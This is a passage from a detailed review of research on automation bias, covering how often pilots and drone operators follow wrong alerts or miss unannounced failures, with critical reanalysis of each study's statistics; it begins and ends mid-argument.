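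A plausible reason for the difference is that a command display saves the pilot from having to work out what to do from a diagnosis, which removes a chance to notice that something does not fit. The evidence for this is thin. By the counts above, each display was wrong on only 36 icing approaches, flown by nine pilots, so two or three unusually trusting pilots in one group could account for much of the gap.

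### From a stall rate to an acceptance rate

It is tempting to read the 88.89% as the probability that a pilot follows wrong advice. The two quantities are related by

P(stall | wrong advice) = a × s₁ + (1 − a) × s₀,

where a is the probability that the pilot acts on the advice, s₁ is the probability of a stall for a pilot who does, and s₀ is the probability for one who does not. The experiment measured the left-hand side, but the risk calculation needs a.

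The observed stall rate fits three different values of a, the share of pilots who acted on the wrong information, equally well. If everyone who acted on it stalled, and those who rejected it stalled 30% of the time, as pilots without an aid did, a would be 84%. But pilots who distrust the aid may lose time working out what is really happening, and stall before they finish. If those who rejected the information stalled 70% of the time for that reason, a would be only 63%. If instead one in ten of those who acted on the information recovered, and those who rejected it stalled 30% of the time, a would be 98%.

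Pilots stalled on 18% of approaches even when the aid was accurate, so the stall rate does not directly measure whether they followed its advice. Some may have ignored good advice, and others may have followed it too late or flown the recovery badly. The status display is harder to assess because it recommended no action. A pilot shown a wrong status had to draw the wrong conclusion from it before taking any action that could be counted.

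It is also debatable whether these were commission errors, because the contradicting information was mostly the feel of the aircraft, which may not have meant much to a pilot who had never experienced a stalled tailplane. By contrast, Layton's pilots could see the storms on a map, and Pritchett's had a gauge whose reading conflicted with the screen.

Pritchett's experiment is useful here because it recorded actions and outcomes separately. Up to seven of the 12 pilots began to follow the wrong advice and four crashed, so as many as three of the seven stopped in time. The crash rate alone would put acceptance at 33%, when it may have been as high as 58%. In the icing study, the stall rate could easily overstate acceptance, because there may have been more stalls than acceptances.

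A crew can also follow automated advice for a while and then stop. Mosier and colleagues describe how the crew of Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380 that had an engine failure after leaving Singapore in 2010, spent much of a 90-minute emergency working through many automated action items. The system repeatedly directed them to actions they had already completed, while a fuel leak unbalanced the aircraft. The crew eventually put the list aside, concentrated on what was still working, and landed safely. Scoring that crew as having either accepted or rejected the advice would be arbitrary.

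### Giving pilots the aid's confidence

An aid's overall reliability is of little use to a pilot deciding whether to trust a particular warning. Suppose an aid that distinguishes wing ice from tail ice is right 95% of the time in easy cases and 45% of the time in hard ones. If the two kinds of case are equally common, it is right 70% of the time overall. A pilot who knows only the overall figure should always follow the aid, and will be wrong in 30% of cases. A pilot who can tell easy cases from hard ones could do the opposite of what the aid suggests in the hard ones, and would be wrong in 25% of cases overall. This is a small gain, and the pilot could gain more by treating the advice in hard cases as a first guess and watching closely for signs that it is wrong.

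In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested this idea with an icing aid based on a neural network. There were two groups of 15 instructor pilots, and each pilot flew 28 approaches, for a total of 420 per group. One group knew only the system's overall reliability. The other also saw a continually updated indication of the system's confidence in its current assessment.

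Pilots with the updated information had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working, and they estimated the system's accuracy more precisely. The reversals suggest that pilots who knew the advice was uncertain may have treated a bad response from the aircraft as evidence against it, while other pilots would have kept following it. If so, some of the improvement came after pilots had already accepted wrong advice, and the fall in stalls would overstate any fall in acceptance.

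This experiment did not reproduce the difference between status and command displays. That is not very surprising, since the difference came from so few pilots in 2001, and it weakens the case for choosing one type of display over the other. The evidence that inaccurate information does harm is stronger, because the gap between 89% and 30% or 37.5% is too large for a few unusual pilots to explain.

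More recent work with pilots has moved away from the question of whether to accept a recommendation. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of support for 32 professional pilots making decisions about diversions, in which a crew gives up on its planned destination and chooses another airport. One system centred on recommendations, which make pilots reason backward from a proposed answer to whether it is sound. The other provided what the researchers call continuous support, which helps pilots with their own reasoning as the situation develops, so that they can work forward to an answer.

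Pilots with continuous support thought more about matters beyond the system's limits, and they decided faster when they also had recommendations. In their comments, pilots preferred tools that help them gather information quickly to tools that recommend an airport. Similarly, Layton and colleagues observed 30 years earlier that pilots who had to build a route leg by leg thought more about whether the forecast might be wrong. These findings do not measure how often pilots accept wrong advice, and pilots who prefer an aid that leaves the choice open may still choose the wrong airport when its information is wrong.

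## How often do pilots miss events that the automation does not announce?

Pilots can check an automated aid's wrong advice, but when the aid stays silent, they have to notice the problem without a prompt. Pilots in Mosier's 1998 simulation missed about 55% of these unannounced events. In a NASA analysis that pooled dozens of simulator studies, the miss rate for unexpected events was 32%, but few of those events were automation failures. In a 2023 experiment, all 20 pilots noticed a hazard that the autopilot was masking, but eight noticed it only after the aircraft's nose had begun to rise out of control.

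### Clearances that did not load

The pilots who received the false engine fire message in 1998 also met three events that the automation did not announce. An altitude clearance (air traffic control's permission to fly at a new height) did not load into the aircraft's systems, the aircraft did not carry out a heading change, and a radio frequency loaded wrongly. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots missed about 55% of these events overall. Later accounts of this result also tend to leave out the number of pilots.

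The 55% figure is an average over events of very different importance. In both the 1998 study and the 2001 experiment with two-person crews, pilots missed the more consequential events less often. A wrong altitude can put an aircraft in the path of another, whereas a wrong frequency usually leads to an unanswered radio call. Some misses may reflect sensible priorities, since a busy pilot should check the altitude before the radio. Applying 55% to every unannounced failure would probably overstate the risk from the serious ones.

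When a clearance fails to load, no light or sound alerts the pilot, who has to notice unprompted that a number has not changed. *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), the journal account of Skitka's experiment with student pairs, reports that training about automation bias reduced commission errors, such as acting on a false alert, but not omission errors. This may be because people who have learned to verify every alert get a reminder each time one appears, but get no reminder to check when the automation misses an event.

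The simulations with professional pilots don't show how many of these events the pilots would have missed without automation. According to Skitka, researchers had assumed that automation makes people less vigilant until she tested the idea on students. The students missed 3% of the events without an aid and 41% of the same events when they had an aid that didn't announce them.

### Pooling the rare events

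A simulator study can usually collect only one observation of a truly surprising event per pilot, because a pilot who has met one surprise expects another. Researchers at San Jose State University, NASA's Ames Research Center and the company Alion therefore pooled many small studies of off-nominal events, which are rare, unexpected events outside normal operations, such as another aircraft on the runway. They wanted realistic miss rates for computer models of pilots, so that they could use the models to test procedures planned for NextGen, the modernisation of US air traffic.

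The analysis appeared in several versions, which include different numbers of studies. *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) counts 35. *Identification of Pilot Performance Parameters for Human Performance Models of Off-Nominal Events* (Gore, Hooey and colleagues, 2010) counts 34, of which 26 reported miss rates. The numbered list in its appendix skips 32 and ends at 35, which may explain the higher count in the first paper. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009), the journal article, uses 25 studies from 18 publications.

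To qualify, a study had to test pilots who had not been trained for the event or warned about it. The event had to have a clear beginning, such as a light coming on, and require a response that the experimenters could measure. The researchers left out problems that develop slowly or involve conflicting cues, which makes the miss rates easier to interpret but excludes many of the ways automation fails.

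*Predicting the Unpredictable* (Hooey, Wickens and colleagues, 2009) explains the pooling with an example. If pilots missed 1 event out of 5 in one study and 30 out of 50 in another, the pooled miss rate is 31 out of 55, or 56%. A simple average would be 40%. Weighting by sample size prevents a study of five pilots from counting as much as a study of fifty, but a large study of one kind of event can then largely determine the rate for a category that contains several kinds.

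The miss rates also use two kinds of denominator. Where possible, the researchers divided the number of pilots who missed an event by the number who experienced it. If a study had several events per pilot and did not report the first one separately, they divided missed events by total events. Their significance tests treat all observations as independent, although some pilots contributed several, so the results look somewhat more certain than they are.

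### Which events were failures of automation?

All the events in the pooled data were visible to a pilot who looked in the right place, but they were otherwise quite different. Only one of the four kinds in the table was a kind for which a miss counted as an omission error in the sense used here.

| Kind of event | Example | What a miss means |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard outside | Aircraft on the runway, radio tower in the flight path | The pilot missed something that no system was normally expected to announce |
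| Alert on the instrument panel | Warning light, severe weather alert | The automation announced the event and the pilot missed the announcement |
| Wrong clearance | Instruction to climb to an altitude below the current one | The pilot accepted a wrong message, which is closer to a commission error |
| Silent failure of automation | Clearance that did not load | The pilot made an omission error |

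Among the 18 publications behind the journal article, Mosier's 1998 paper is the clearest example of the last kind. An experiment by Beringer and Harris on autopilot malfunctions is in the longer list of 34 studies but did not supply any of the article's miss rates. The 32% is therefore best read as a rate for missing unexpected events in general. It can't be used as P(operator errs | automation has failed), because in most cases no automation had failed.

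The 32% miss rate also appears to leave out most of the wrong clearances, although Gore and colleagues describe it as covering all types of event. Their counts by location add up to 298 misses in 938 opportunities (32%). Only 261 of those opportunities were inside the cockpit, whereas their separate analysis of clearances has 446, of which pilots missed 289 (65%). Adding these to the total would raise the overall miss rate to about 42%.

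Pilots missed clearance errors more often when the clearance came by datalink, as text on a screen, than when it came by voice. They missed 260 of 378 errors (69%) with datalink alone and 6 of 18 (33%) with voice alone. For clearances that came both ways, the report's main comparison gives 19 of 50 (38%), but two more detailed breakdowns both add up to 23 of 50 (46%). If 23 is correct, hearing the clearance as well as reading it lowered the miss rate by 23 percentage points, not the 31 that the report gives.

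With datalink alone, pilots missed 107 of 198 clearances (54%) that were impossible to follow and 153 of 180 (85%) that were possible but inappropriate, such as a turn onto a taxiway with an aircraft coming the other way. The rate on real flights may be lower than 85% because, as Gore and colleagues point out, people in an experiment tend to go along with an odd instruction that they might question at work.

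### Surprise, location and a tunnel on the screen

The researchers compared each pilot's first off-nominal event with later ones, and events outside the window with those on the instrument panel.

| | Outside the window | Inside the cockpit |
|---|---|---|
| First event | 80 of 161 missed (50%) | 14 of 34 missed (41%) |
| Later events | 92 of 406 missed (23%) | 89 of 219 missed (41%) |

Overall, pilots missed 94 of 195 first events (48%) and 181 of 625 later ones (29%). Automation in service fails so rarely that most failures are more like a first event than a later one, so a study that averages over many failures per pilot may give too low a rate. The table shows this effect only for events outside, however. Hooey and colleagues suggest that pilots already expect the occasional problem on the panel from their ordinary flying, so the first one in a simulator surprises them less. That is plausible,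 but the cell for first events in the cockpit has only 14 misses in it. (Mosier's study contributed to the cell below, for later events in the cockpit, because her pilots met several events each.)

A display called a highway-in-the-sky accounts for part of the effect of surprise on how often pilots miss events outside the window. It draws the planned route as a tunnel in perspective, which the pilot steers through. In all the pooled studies of this display, it was on the instrument panel, so pilots had a good reason to look down. Pilots using it missed 50 of 91 first events outside (55%), compared with 19 of 58 (33%) for pilots without it. For all outside events, including later ones, pilots missed 72 of 159 (45%) with the display and 111 of 494 (22%) without it.

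Many of the first events came from studies with the highway display, so a fairer test of surprise compares first and later events separately for pilots with and without the display. Subtracting the first events from the totals leaves 92 misses in 436 opportunities (21%) for pilots without the display and 22 in 68 (32%) for pilots with it. The miss rate was therefore higher for first events than for later ones, by about 12 percentage points without the display and 23 with it. Both differences are smaller than the 27 points in the table above, but they still suggest that surprise matters.

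Gore and colleagues propose a formula for simulations that subtracts 0.12 from the miss rate for an expected event to get the rate for a surprising one. The sign is wrong, because subtracting predicts that pilots miss surprising events less often than expected ones. A risk model that uses these results is therefore better based on the counts than on the formula.

The effect of location is less reliable. In three of the four versions, pilots missed a larger share of events inside the cockpit (103 of 261, or 39%) than outside (195 of 677, or 29%). But the conference paper by Wickens and colleagues that counts 35 studies reports the opposite, with 55% missed outside and 19% inside, even though its conclusion refers to an advantage for events in the forward view. The paper does not explain the difference, and the later versions do not mention it.

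The highway display was working properly when pilots missed the aircraft on the runway. Automation caused these misses in a broad sense, because the display drew pilots' attention away from the window, but the cause was not a warning system that failed to alert them. Correcting misplaced trust, for example by telling pilots how often a warning system fails, would therefore do little for someone looking at a compelling picture of the route. Gore and colleagues suggest instead that one pilot should look outside whenever the other is using the display.

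That remedy needs a second pilot, but many of the pooled studies, particularly those with the highway display, tested pilots flying alone. Gore and colleagues presume that two people would miss fewer events. Skitka's student pairs did no better than individuals, but both members of each pair watched the same instruments. A crew that divides the work might do better.

### A model of where pilots look

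The researchers used the pooled miss rates to test N-SEEV, a computer model that simulates a pilot's eye movements and predicts whether the pilot will notice an event. The name stands for noticing, salience, expectancy, effort and value. The model divides the pilot's view into areas, such as the window, the altimeter and the engine display, and gives each one an attractiveness:

attractiveness = salience − effort + expectancy + value

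Salience is how conspicuous an area is, effort is how far the eye has to travel to reach it, expectancy is how often something changes there, and value is the importance of the task the area serves. The more attractive an area is, the more likely the simulated eye is to move there next. If there are only two areas, and staying and moving are equally attractive, the eye has a 50% chance of moving.

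The simulated eye makes two fixations per second. The model counts a miss if the eye has not reached an event within 15 fixations, or 7.5 seconds, of its appearance. The researchers ran each condition 1,000 times and used the share of runs that ended in a miss as the predicted miss rate. They simulated a first event by setting its expectancy to zero, and the highway display by raising the expectancy and value of the instrument that showed it. The simulated eye spent 10% of its time on the window with the highway display and 20% without it.

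| Condition | Observed miss rate | Predicted miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| First event, outside | 50% | 39% |
| Later event, outside | 23% | 29% |
| Later event, inside | 41% | 48% |
| First event, outside, with highway display | 55% | 41% |
| First event, outside, without highway display | 33% | 28% |

Wickens and colleagues report a correlation of 0.73 between predicted and observed values, with every prediction within 14 percentage points of the observation. The model also correctly predicts the direction of all three comparisons. But the correlation is based on only six points, and only five are distinct, because the later event outside belongs to two comparisons and is counted twice. Counting it once reduces the correlation to about 0.67. Even with six separate points, a correlation of 0.73 or stronger in either direction would occur by chance about one time in ten.

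The model's predictions are off by an average of 8 percentage points across the six data points. Guessing the average observed rate, 37.5%, regardless of conditions would be off by an average of 11. The researchers also chose some settings, including the expectancy of a later event, partly because they fitted these data better. The model is therefore a reasonable guide to which of two cockpit designs will lead to more misses, but a weak guide to the actual probability of a miss.

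The model is even weaker for silent automation, because it predicts only whether pilots notice a visible change. In one set of model runs, the predicted miss rate for an event on the main attitude display was 22% when a signal appeared and 60% when one disappeared. A clearance that never loads is harder than either, since nothing on the display changes. The model also has no separate term for trust in the automation, though an analyst could represent trust by lowering the expectancy of the instruments that a trusting pilot would neglect.

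### How long silent failures go unnoticed

Twelve of the studies that Gore and colleagues collected recorded how long pilots took to respond. These response times cover autopilot failures, which are mostly absent from the miss rates. Two of the researchers rated how critical each event was by whether missing it would have led to a mishap in a real flight. Pilots took an average of 14.2 seconds to respond to less critical events, which included autopilot malfunctions, and 5.0 seconds to respond to highly critical ones, such as engine failures and runway incursions.

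The report describes this difference as not significant (p = 0.18). But its test statistic (t = 2.69 with 14 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.018, so the decimal point is probably in the wrong place and the difference is significant. The difference agrees with Mosier's finding that pilots miss consequential events less often. It doesn't show that importance is the cause, because an engine failure is also easier to notice than an autopilot fault.

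Two of the studies compared pilots whose detection aid had failed with pilots who had no aid. The average response time was 7.7 seconds with the failed aid and 5.1 seconds without one. This is the right way to test whether automation makes pilots slower, but the difference was far from significant (p = 0.71) because the test treated each study as a single observation. Gore and colleagues nevertheless suggest multiplying response times by 1.5 in simulations whenever an aid fails. That number is little more than a placeholder because it is based on only two studies.

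### Failures that the autopilot hides

An autopilot can also make a failure harder to detect by compensating for its effects. In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet. The autopilot countered the resulting roll, so the crew did not feel the aircraft approaching the limit of what the controls could correct. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew regained control.

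Van den Eijkel's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Pilot Detection of Masked Hazards and Failures in Manual and Automated Flight* (2023), tested whether pilots detect masked hazards and failures later on autopilot than when flying by hand. Twenty licensed pilots from various airlines flew a moving simulator of the Piper Seneca, a small twin-engined aircraft. Each flew alone and faced the same two problems twice, once on autopilot and once by hand. The control column moved with the autopilot's inputs, so pilots could see or feel what the autopilot was doing.

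In one scenario, the left engine lost all its power over 60 seconds. If the pilot did nothing, the autopilot would lose control after 72 seconds. In the other, ice gradually made the nose rise and weakened the elevator's control of pitch. The autopilot compensated by pushing the column forward until it reached its limit after 92 seconds.

Pilots took almost the same average time to detect the engine failure on autopilot (20.4 seconds) as when flying by hand (20.8 seconds), but they used different cues. When flying by hand, 13 of the 20 first noticed the movement of the aircraft or the need to correct it. On autopilot, 13 first noticed the falling engine pressure, and nobody mentioned the movement of the column. The autopilot hid one cue, but others were available, and pilots who did not have to steer may have had more time to look at the gauges.

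In the icing scenario, the only early sign on autopilot was the column moving forward. Pilots took an average of 77.7 seconds to notice the problem on autopilot and 69.8 seconds when flying by hand, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058). The averages understate the practical difference, because eight of the 20 pilots on autopilot noticed only when the column had reached its limit and the nose was already rising. When flying by hand, all 20 noticed because they had to keep trimming the nose down, and the slowest took 92 seconds.

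On autopilot, therefore, either 0 or 8 of the 20 pilots missed the problem, depending on whether the deadline for noticing it is the end of the scenario or the loss of control. The second figure is more useful for a risk calculation, because a pilot who learns of the problem from the aircraft's sudden movement is too late to prevent the loss of control. With only 20 pilots, that rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%.

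It is debatable whether this was an automation omission, because the simulated autopilot had no function for announcing ice and was working as designed. But under official guidance, designers of large aircraft should consider that an autopilot may mask a problem from the crew, and pilots of smaller aircraft should consider not using the autopilot when they see ice on the aircraft. One could reasonably expect an autopilot to warn the pilot when it is about to reach the limit of its control, so the event is at least close to the definition.

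The pilots were probably more alert than they would be on an ordinary flight. Van den Eijkel concealed the experiment's purpose by telling them it was about the simulator's realism. But he also asked them to call out anything unusual, and six of their eight flights contained some failure or hazard. Three pilots made remarks suggesting that they recognised a problem from an earlier flight. Pilots could well miss a first failure on a quiet flight more often than these pilots missed theirs.

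Thirteen of the pilots had their hands on the column when the icing began with the autopilot on. According to the counts in the thesis, 11 of them noticed the problem before the loss of control, compared with one of the seven whose hands were off the column. If hand position made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But the pilots chose where to put their hands, so those who held the column may have been the more careful monitors. Holding the controls would also not help in aircraft whose controls stay still while the autopilot steers.

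## How often do drone operators follow wrong alerts or miss unannounced failures?

A drone operator on the ground cannot feel the aircraft move, so the gauges and alerts at the control station are often the only sign of a failure. In one drone simulation, busy student pilots detected 92% of equipment failures without an alerting aid and only 42% with an aid that often gave false alarms. The aid had announced nearly all of the failures, so the 58% that the pilots missed is not a miss rate for unannounced failures. In a related laboratory task that gives clearer rates for each error, students accepted 35% of false alarms and missed 5% of unannounced failures.

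### The Illinois drone simulator

In the early 2000s, the US Army needed four people to operate a Hunter or Shadow drone. One flew the aircraft and watched its systems, and another searched for targets with the camera. The Army planned to give both jobs to a single operator, who might also have to control several drones. In *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment*, Wickens, Dixon and Chang (2003) at the University of Illinois tested how well 24 pilots could do both jobs in a simulator with one drone and with two. The pilots did worse at every task with two drones. Auditory alerts for equipment failures helped, because pilots could hear them while looking at something else.

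Later experiments in this simulator used unreliable alerts. On each leg of a mission, the pilot flew to a target, circled it, zoomed in with the camera and answered a question, such as what weapons were on the south side of a building. On the way, the pilot searched the camera picture for small camouflaged targets. The pilot also had to watch four gauges with green and red zones and report any failure.

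*Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) reports two experiments, with 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots. When the aid was unreliable, false alarms were associated with poorer performance on the gauge task, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks.

In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) repeated part of this work with an eye tracker. Each of the 39 student pilots flew nine legs after a practice leg and met ten equipment failures. If a pilot did not report a failure within 30 seconds, the screen flashed red and an alarm announced that the pilot had missed it.

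One group had no aid, and another had an aid that was always right. A third had a false-alarm-prone aid, which gave three false alarms and missed one failure. The fourth had a miss-prone aid, which missed three failures and gave one false alarm. The researchers told pilots which kind of error to expect but not how often. Workload was high if a failure began while the pilot was inspecting a target with the camera.

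| Measure | No aid | Always right | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, low workload | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Failures detected, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Mean response time, low workload | 7.2 s | 2.2 s | 3.0 s | 3.4 s |
| Mean response time, high workload | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Time to first look at the gauges, high workload | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
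| Share of gaze on the gauges, low workload | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Camouflaged targets found, low workload | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

According to the paper, both imperfect aids were 60% reliable. That figure evidently comes from four errors in ten events, but it is unclear whether the ten include the false alarms. If they do, six of the nine alerts from the false-alarm-prone aid were true, and if they don't, nine of 12 were. Either way, pilots were slow to act on alerts that were right at least two-thirds of the time.

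The study had 39 participants, but these results come from fewer people. The degrees of freedom in the statistical tests of detection correspond to 30 pilots, or seven or eight per group. The paper gives p = 0.04 for the difference between 42% and 58%, but this appears to come from a one-sided test, and the more usual two-sided test would give about 0.07. The evidence that one aid was worse than the other is weaker than the evidence that both were worse than no aid when pilots were busy.

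### How false alarms and misses change what operators do

The researchers designed these experiments around the reliance-compliance model, which Joachim Meyer proposed in 2001. In this model, false alarms reduce compliance, so operators hesitate before acting on an alert. Misses reduce reliance, so operators watch the gauges more closely and have less attention for other work. In the strictest version, each type of error affects only one of the two behaviors.

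The eye-tracking data fit most of this. Pilots with the miss-prone aid looked at the gauges about four seconds after an alert, as quickly as pilots whose aid was always right. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid took 16 seconds. They also seem to have spent about seven seconds more than the always-right group between looking and responding, presumably to check whether the alert was true. (The 19 seconds for unaided pilots is hard to reconcile with their mean response time of 11.5 seconds, since they had to look before they could respond. The two averages may cover different failures.)

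Between alerts, pilots with the miss-prone aid spent more time looking at the gauges than pilots with no aid. The paper's gaze shares add up to more than 100% in every group, so they are better for comparing groups than as exact percentages. Pilots with the miss-prone aid also found the fewest camouflaged targets, which suggests that the extra watching hurt their search, though the differences in target detection were only marginally significant (p = 0.10).

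It also didn't help them detect failures when they were busy, possibly because the gaze data come from quiet periods. A pilot who checks the gauges diligently while flying to a target may stop checking them and rely on the alert while examining a building through the camera, when they have the least attention to spare.

The results for the false-alarm-prone aid fit the strict model less well. Pilots with this aid looked at the gauges about twice as much as pilots with the perfect aid, even though their aid almost never missed a failure and they could have ignored the gauges while it was silent. The false alarms seem to have made them distrust the aid when it was silent too.

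### What the detection rates can be used for

The 42% and 58% are shares of all failures under high workload, whether or not the aid announced them, so they are not estimates of the probability that an operator errs when the automation has failed.

The paper does not report how the ten failures were split between low and high workload. If each pilot met five under high workload, those with the false-alarm-prone aid missed 58% of them, or 2.9 on average. At most one of the five was unannounced, so they must have missed at least 1.9 of the other four, or nearly half of the failures that the aid correctly announced. These misses are neither commission nor omission errors, because the aid had alerted the pilot. A risk analyst would need a separate term for the probability that the aid is right and the operator fails to respond.

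Under the same assumption, pilots with the miss-prone aid would have missed 2.1 of the five failures. If all three unannounced failures came while the pilot was busy, and pilots caught every announced one, they missed 70% of the unannounced failures. Both conditions are guesses, so the true rate could be quite different. The paper also does not report how often pilots acted on a false alarm, so it provides no commission rate.

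A slow response counts as a miss only if it comes after a deadline. The deadline in this simulator was 30 seconds, and a shorter one would have produced more misses. To work out how many more, an analyst needs the whole distribution of response times, or at least the share of responses that would have come too late, because groups with the same mean can have different numbers of misses. If every operator responds in 7 seconds, nobody misses a ten-second deadline, but if half respond in 2 seconds and half in 12, the mean is still 7 seconds and half of them miss it.

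Gaze shares are an even less direct measure of error probability, because a pilot who looks away for most of a flight may still look back soon enough to notice a failure.

### Accepting false alarms in the laboratory

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, obtained proper conditional rates by giving people many more automation errors in a simpler simulation with no drone. Thirty-two undergraduates used a joystick to keep a marker on a target while watching a gauge that the researchers had made hard to read. To detect a failure, a student had to work out the gauge's current value and compare it with a safe range that changed every 30 seconds.

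After 20 practice trials, each student had 80 trials, half with a failure. The false-alarm-prone aid announced all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms, so only 56% of its alerts were correct. When it gave no alert, there was never a failure. The miss-prone aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures, so 44% of the trials without an alert had a failure.

Students accepted 35% of the false alarms, which is about 90 of 256 if all eight in the group completed every trial. They missed 5% of the unannounced failures, or about 11 of 224, after the researchers excluded one of the eight students for poor tracking. Both figures are error rates for trials in which the aid was wrong, and students could always check the aid against the gauge.

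Students with the false-alarm-prone aid also reported a failure on 8% of the trials in which nothing was wrong and the aid was silent, which suggests that some of the 35% were ordinary misreadings of a difficult gauge. Subtracting the 8% leaves about 27 percentage points for the false alarm itself, though the 8% comes from only 64 trials. If the unaided students missed failures and reported nonexistent ones equally often, their accuracy implies that they missed about 6% of failures, so the 5% for the miss-prone aid is close to what one would expect from people reading the gauge for themselves.

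The rates of 35% and 5% are much lower than the 65% and 41% that Skitka found among her students. Skitka's aid was wrong or silent on 12 events in 100, whereas this one was wrong on 40% of trials, and the students using it knew in advance which way it would fail. People who expect an error every minute or two have good reason to keep checking. The lower rates therefore apply to operators who have learned to distrust a poor aid, and are weak evidence of how operators respond to the first failure of a good one.

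The experiment also tested more strongly whether the two effects are independent. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to true alerts in 0.37 seconds on average, no slower than students with a perfect aid (0.41 seconds). False alarms slowed the average response to 1.69 seconds. They also worsened tracking before any alert had sounded, when students could have ignored the gauge. Mean tracking error was 243 with the false-alarm-prone aid and 182 with the miss-prone one, a difference that was not significant. The report lists errors of 131 for the perfect aid and 98 for no aid but describes the perfect aid as the better of the two, so those figures are probably switched. In either order, 243 is well above both.

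Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms reduce both compliance and reliance, while misses reduce only reliance. They suggest that false alarms may damage trust in the aid as a whole because they are more noticeable than misses. Alternatively, the frequent sounds may have interrupted the tracking, in which case noise would explain part of the result. The abstract of the 2006 drone paper describes the two effects as relatively independent. Dixon and colleagues later wrote that false alarms appeared to affect both compliance and reliance in the earlier drone experiments too, but that the measures were too insensitive to show it convincingly.

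When the alerting aid in the drone simulator was set to give many false alarms and few misses, busy pilots missed many of the failures it announced. Designers often choose this setting because they reasonably consider an unnecessary alert less harmful than a missed failure. A risk model in which operators always respond to true alerts would overestimate the safety benefit of a low alerting threshold.

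A common rule of thumb is that an aid has to be right at least 70% of the time to be worth having. *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks*, a chapter from the US Army Research Laboratory, traces this rule to a review in which Wickens and Dixon found that aids below this level were worse than no aid. The drone results are consistent with the rule, but two aids with the same overall reliability had different effects, so designers can't judge an aid by its overall reliability alone. The chapter also suggests that people who are better at switching attention may respond differently to false alarms and misses, which could explain some of the conflicting results.

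### Does more automation make operators slower to respond?

*An Investigation of Sensory Information, Levels of Automation, and Piloting Experience* (Williams, 2012) reports a study at the US Federal Aviation Administration's medical institute in Oklahoma City. The study varied how much of the flying was automated, whereas the Illinois experiments varied how good the alerts were. Williams expected operators with more automation to become complacent and respond to failures more slowly, but the results did not support this prediction.

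Sixteen people with pilot's licences and 16 with no flying experience each flew one simulated drone for about 40 minutes. None had operated a drone before. For half of them, the automation flew the route. The other half used a mouse to command each change of heading and altitude. Williams introduced four engine or heading-control failures during each flight. For each failure, a number on the screen turned red. Half the participants also heard an alarm and engine noise. Participants only had to press a button to recover from a failure.

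The level of automation had no significant effect on responses to engine failures. Without sound, 25% of participants failed to respond within five seconds, compared with none of those who had sound. Williams reports this difference as significant (p = 0.033). However, the reported test statistic matches counts of 4 of 16 and 0 of 16, and an exact test, which is more suitable for such small counts, gives p of about 0.10.

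The study found no sign that automation made people slower to respond to an engine failure, but it was too small to rule out a large effect. Only four participants responded slowly, and even if all four had been in the automated group, an exact test would have given a p-value of about 0.10. Williams suggests that the flight may have been too short or the task too simple, although he notes that Parasuraman and colleagues had found complacency after only 20 minutes.

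The automation in this study also announced every failure by turning a number red. The study measured how quickly people noticed that warning, so a slow response was not an omission error, and the 25% can't be used as a rate of missing unannounced failures.

The heading failures came closer to testing how operators respond to unannounced failures, because the aircraft began to drift before the warning appeared. Three of the eight pilots without sound pressed the recovery button before the warning, but none of the eight pilots with sound or the 16 non-pilots did. This hints that people who expect an audible alarm may rely on it to detect failures, though only three pilots responded early.

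Some participants noticed the failure but did not press the button early. They moved the cursor over it and waited for the warning, which was sensible because they had been told the number would turn red once the heading was off by ten degrees. Without the warning, some of them might have acted anyway and others might have waited too long. An experimenter could have tested this by omitting the warning for one of the failures.

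*Effect of pilot and air traffic control experiences* also compared two levels of automation. Pilots, air traffic controllers and people who were neither used a drone simulator in which the automation either acted only with the operator's consent or acted unless the operator objected. This study too found no significant differences in performance, workload or awareness of the situation, either between the two levels or between the groups of people. These general measures could stay the same even if one level led operators to let more wrong actions through.

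### Wrong recommendations when one person supervises several drones

An operator in charge of several drones has less time to examine the information from each one, and may depend on software to interpret the pictures. *The Impact Of Automation Reliability And Operator Fatigue On Performance And Reliance* (2016) describes an experiment in which 131 psychology undergraduates at the University of Central Florida each supervised four simulated drones for two hours, using a decision aid that was sometimes wrong. The students had about an hour of training.

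Students used the aid in two image tasks. In one, they counted green diamonds among other shapes, and the aid highlighted one of eight possible answers. In the other, they had to tell enemy tanks from slightly different friendly ones, and the aid recommended whether to authorise a strike. Students could accept the recommendation or choose another answer. The aid was right 60% of the time for 64 students and 86.7% of the time for the other 67.

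Each student received about 60 strike recommendations, of which about 24 were wrong in the low-reliability group and eight in the high-reliability group. Across both groups, students had roughly 2,000 opportunities to accept a wrong recommendation, far more than in any of the experiments with professional pilots. Accepting one would be a commission error, because the contradicting evidence was in the picture itself.

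However, the researchers measured reliance as the share of all recommendations, right and wrong, that students accepted. Students trusted the more reliable aid more and accepted its recommendations more often, as they should have, but this measure doesn't show how often they accepted wrong ones. A student who accepted 60% of the recommendations from an aid that is right 60% of the time might have accepted every right one and rejected every wrong one, or might have accepted recommendations at random.

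For a choice between two answers, such as whether to authorise a strike, the missing rate can be worked out if the student's accuracy is also known. Let r be the aid's reliability, c the share of correct recommendations that the student accepts, and w the share of wrong ones. If the student answers every item,

agreement = r × c + (1 − r) × w

accuracy = r × c + (1 − r) × (1 − w).

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

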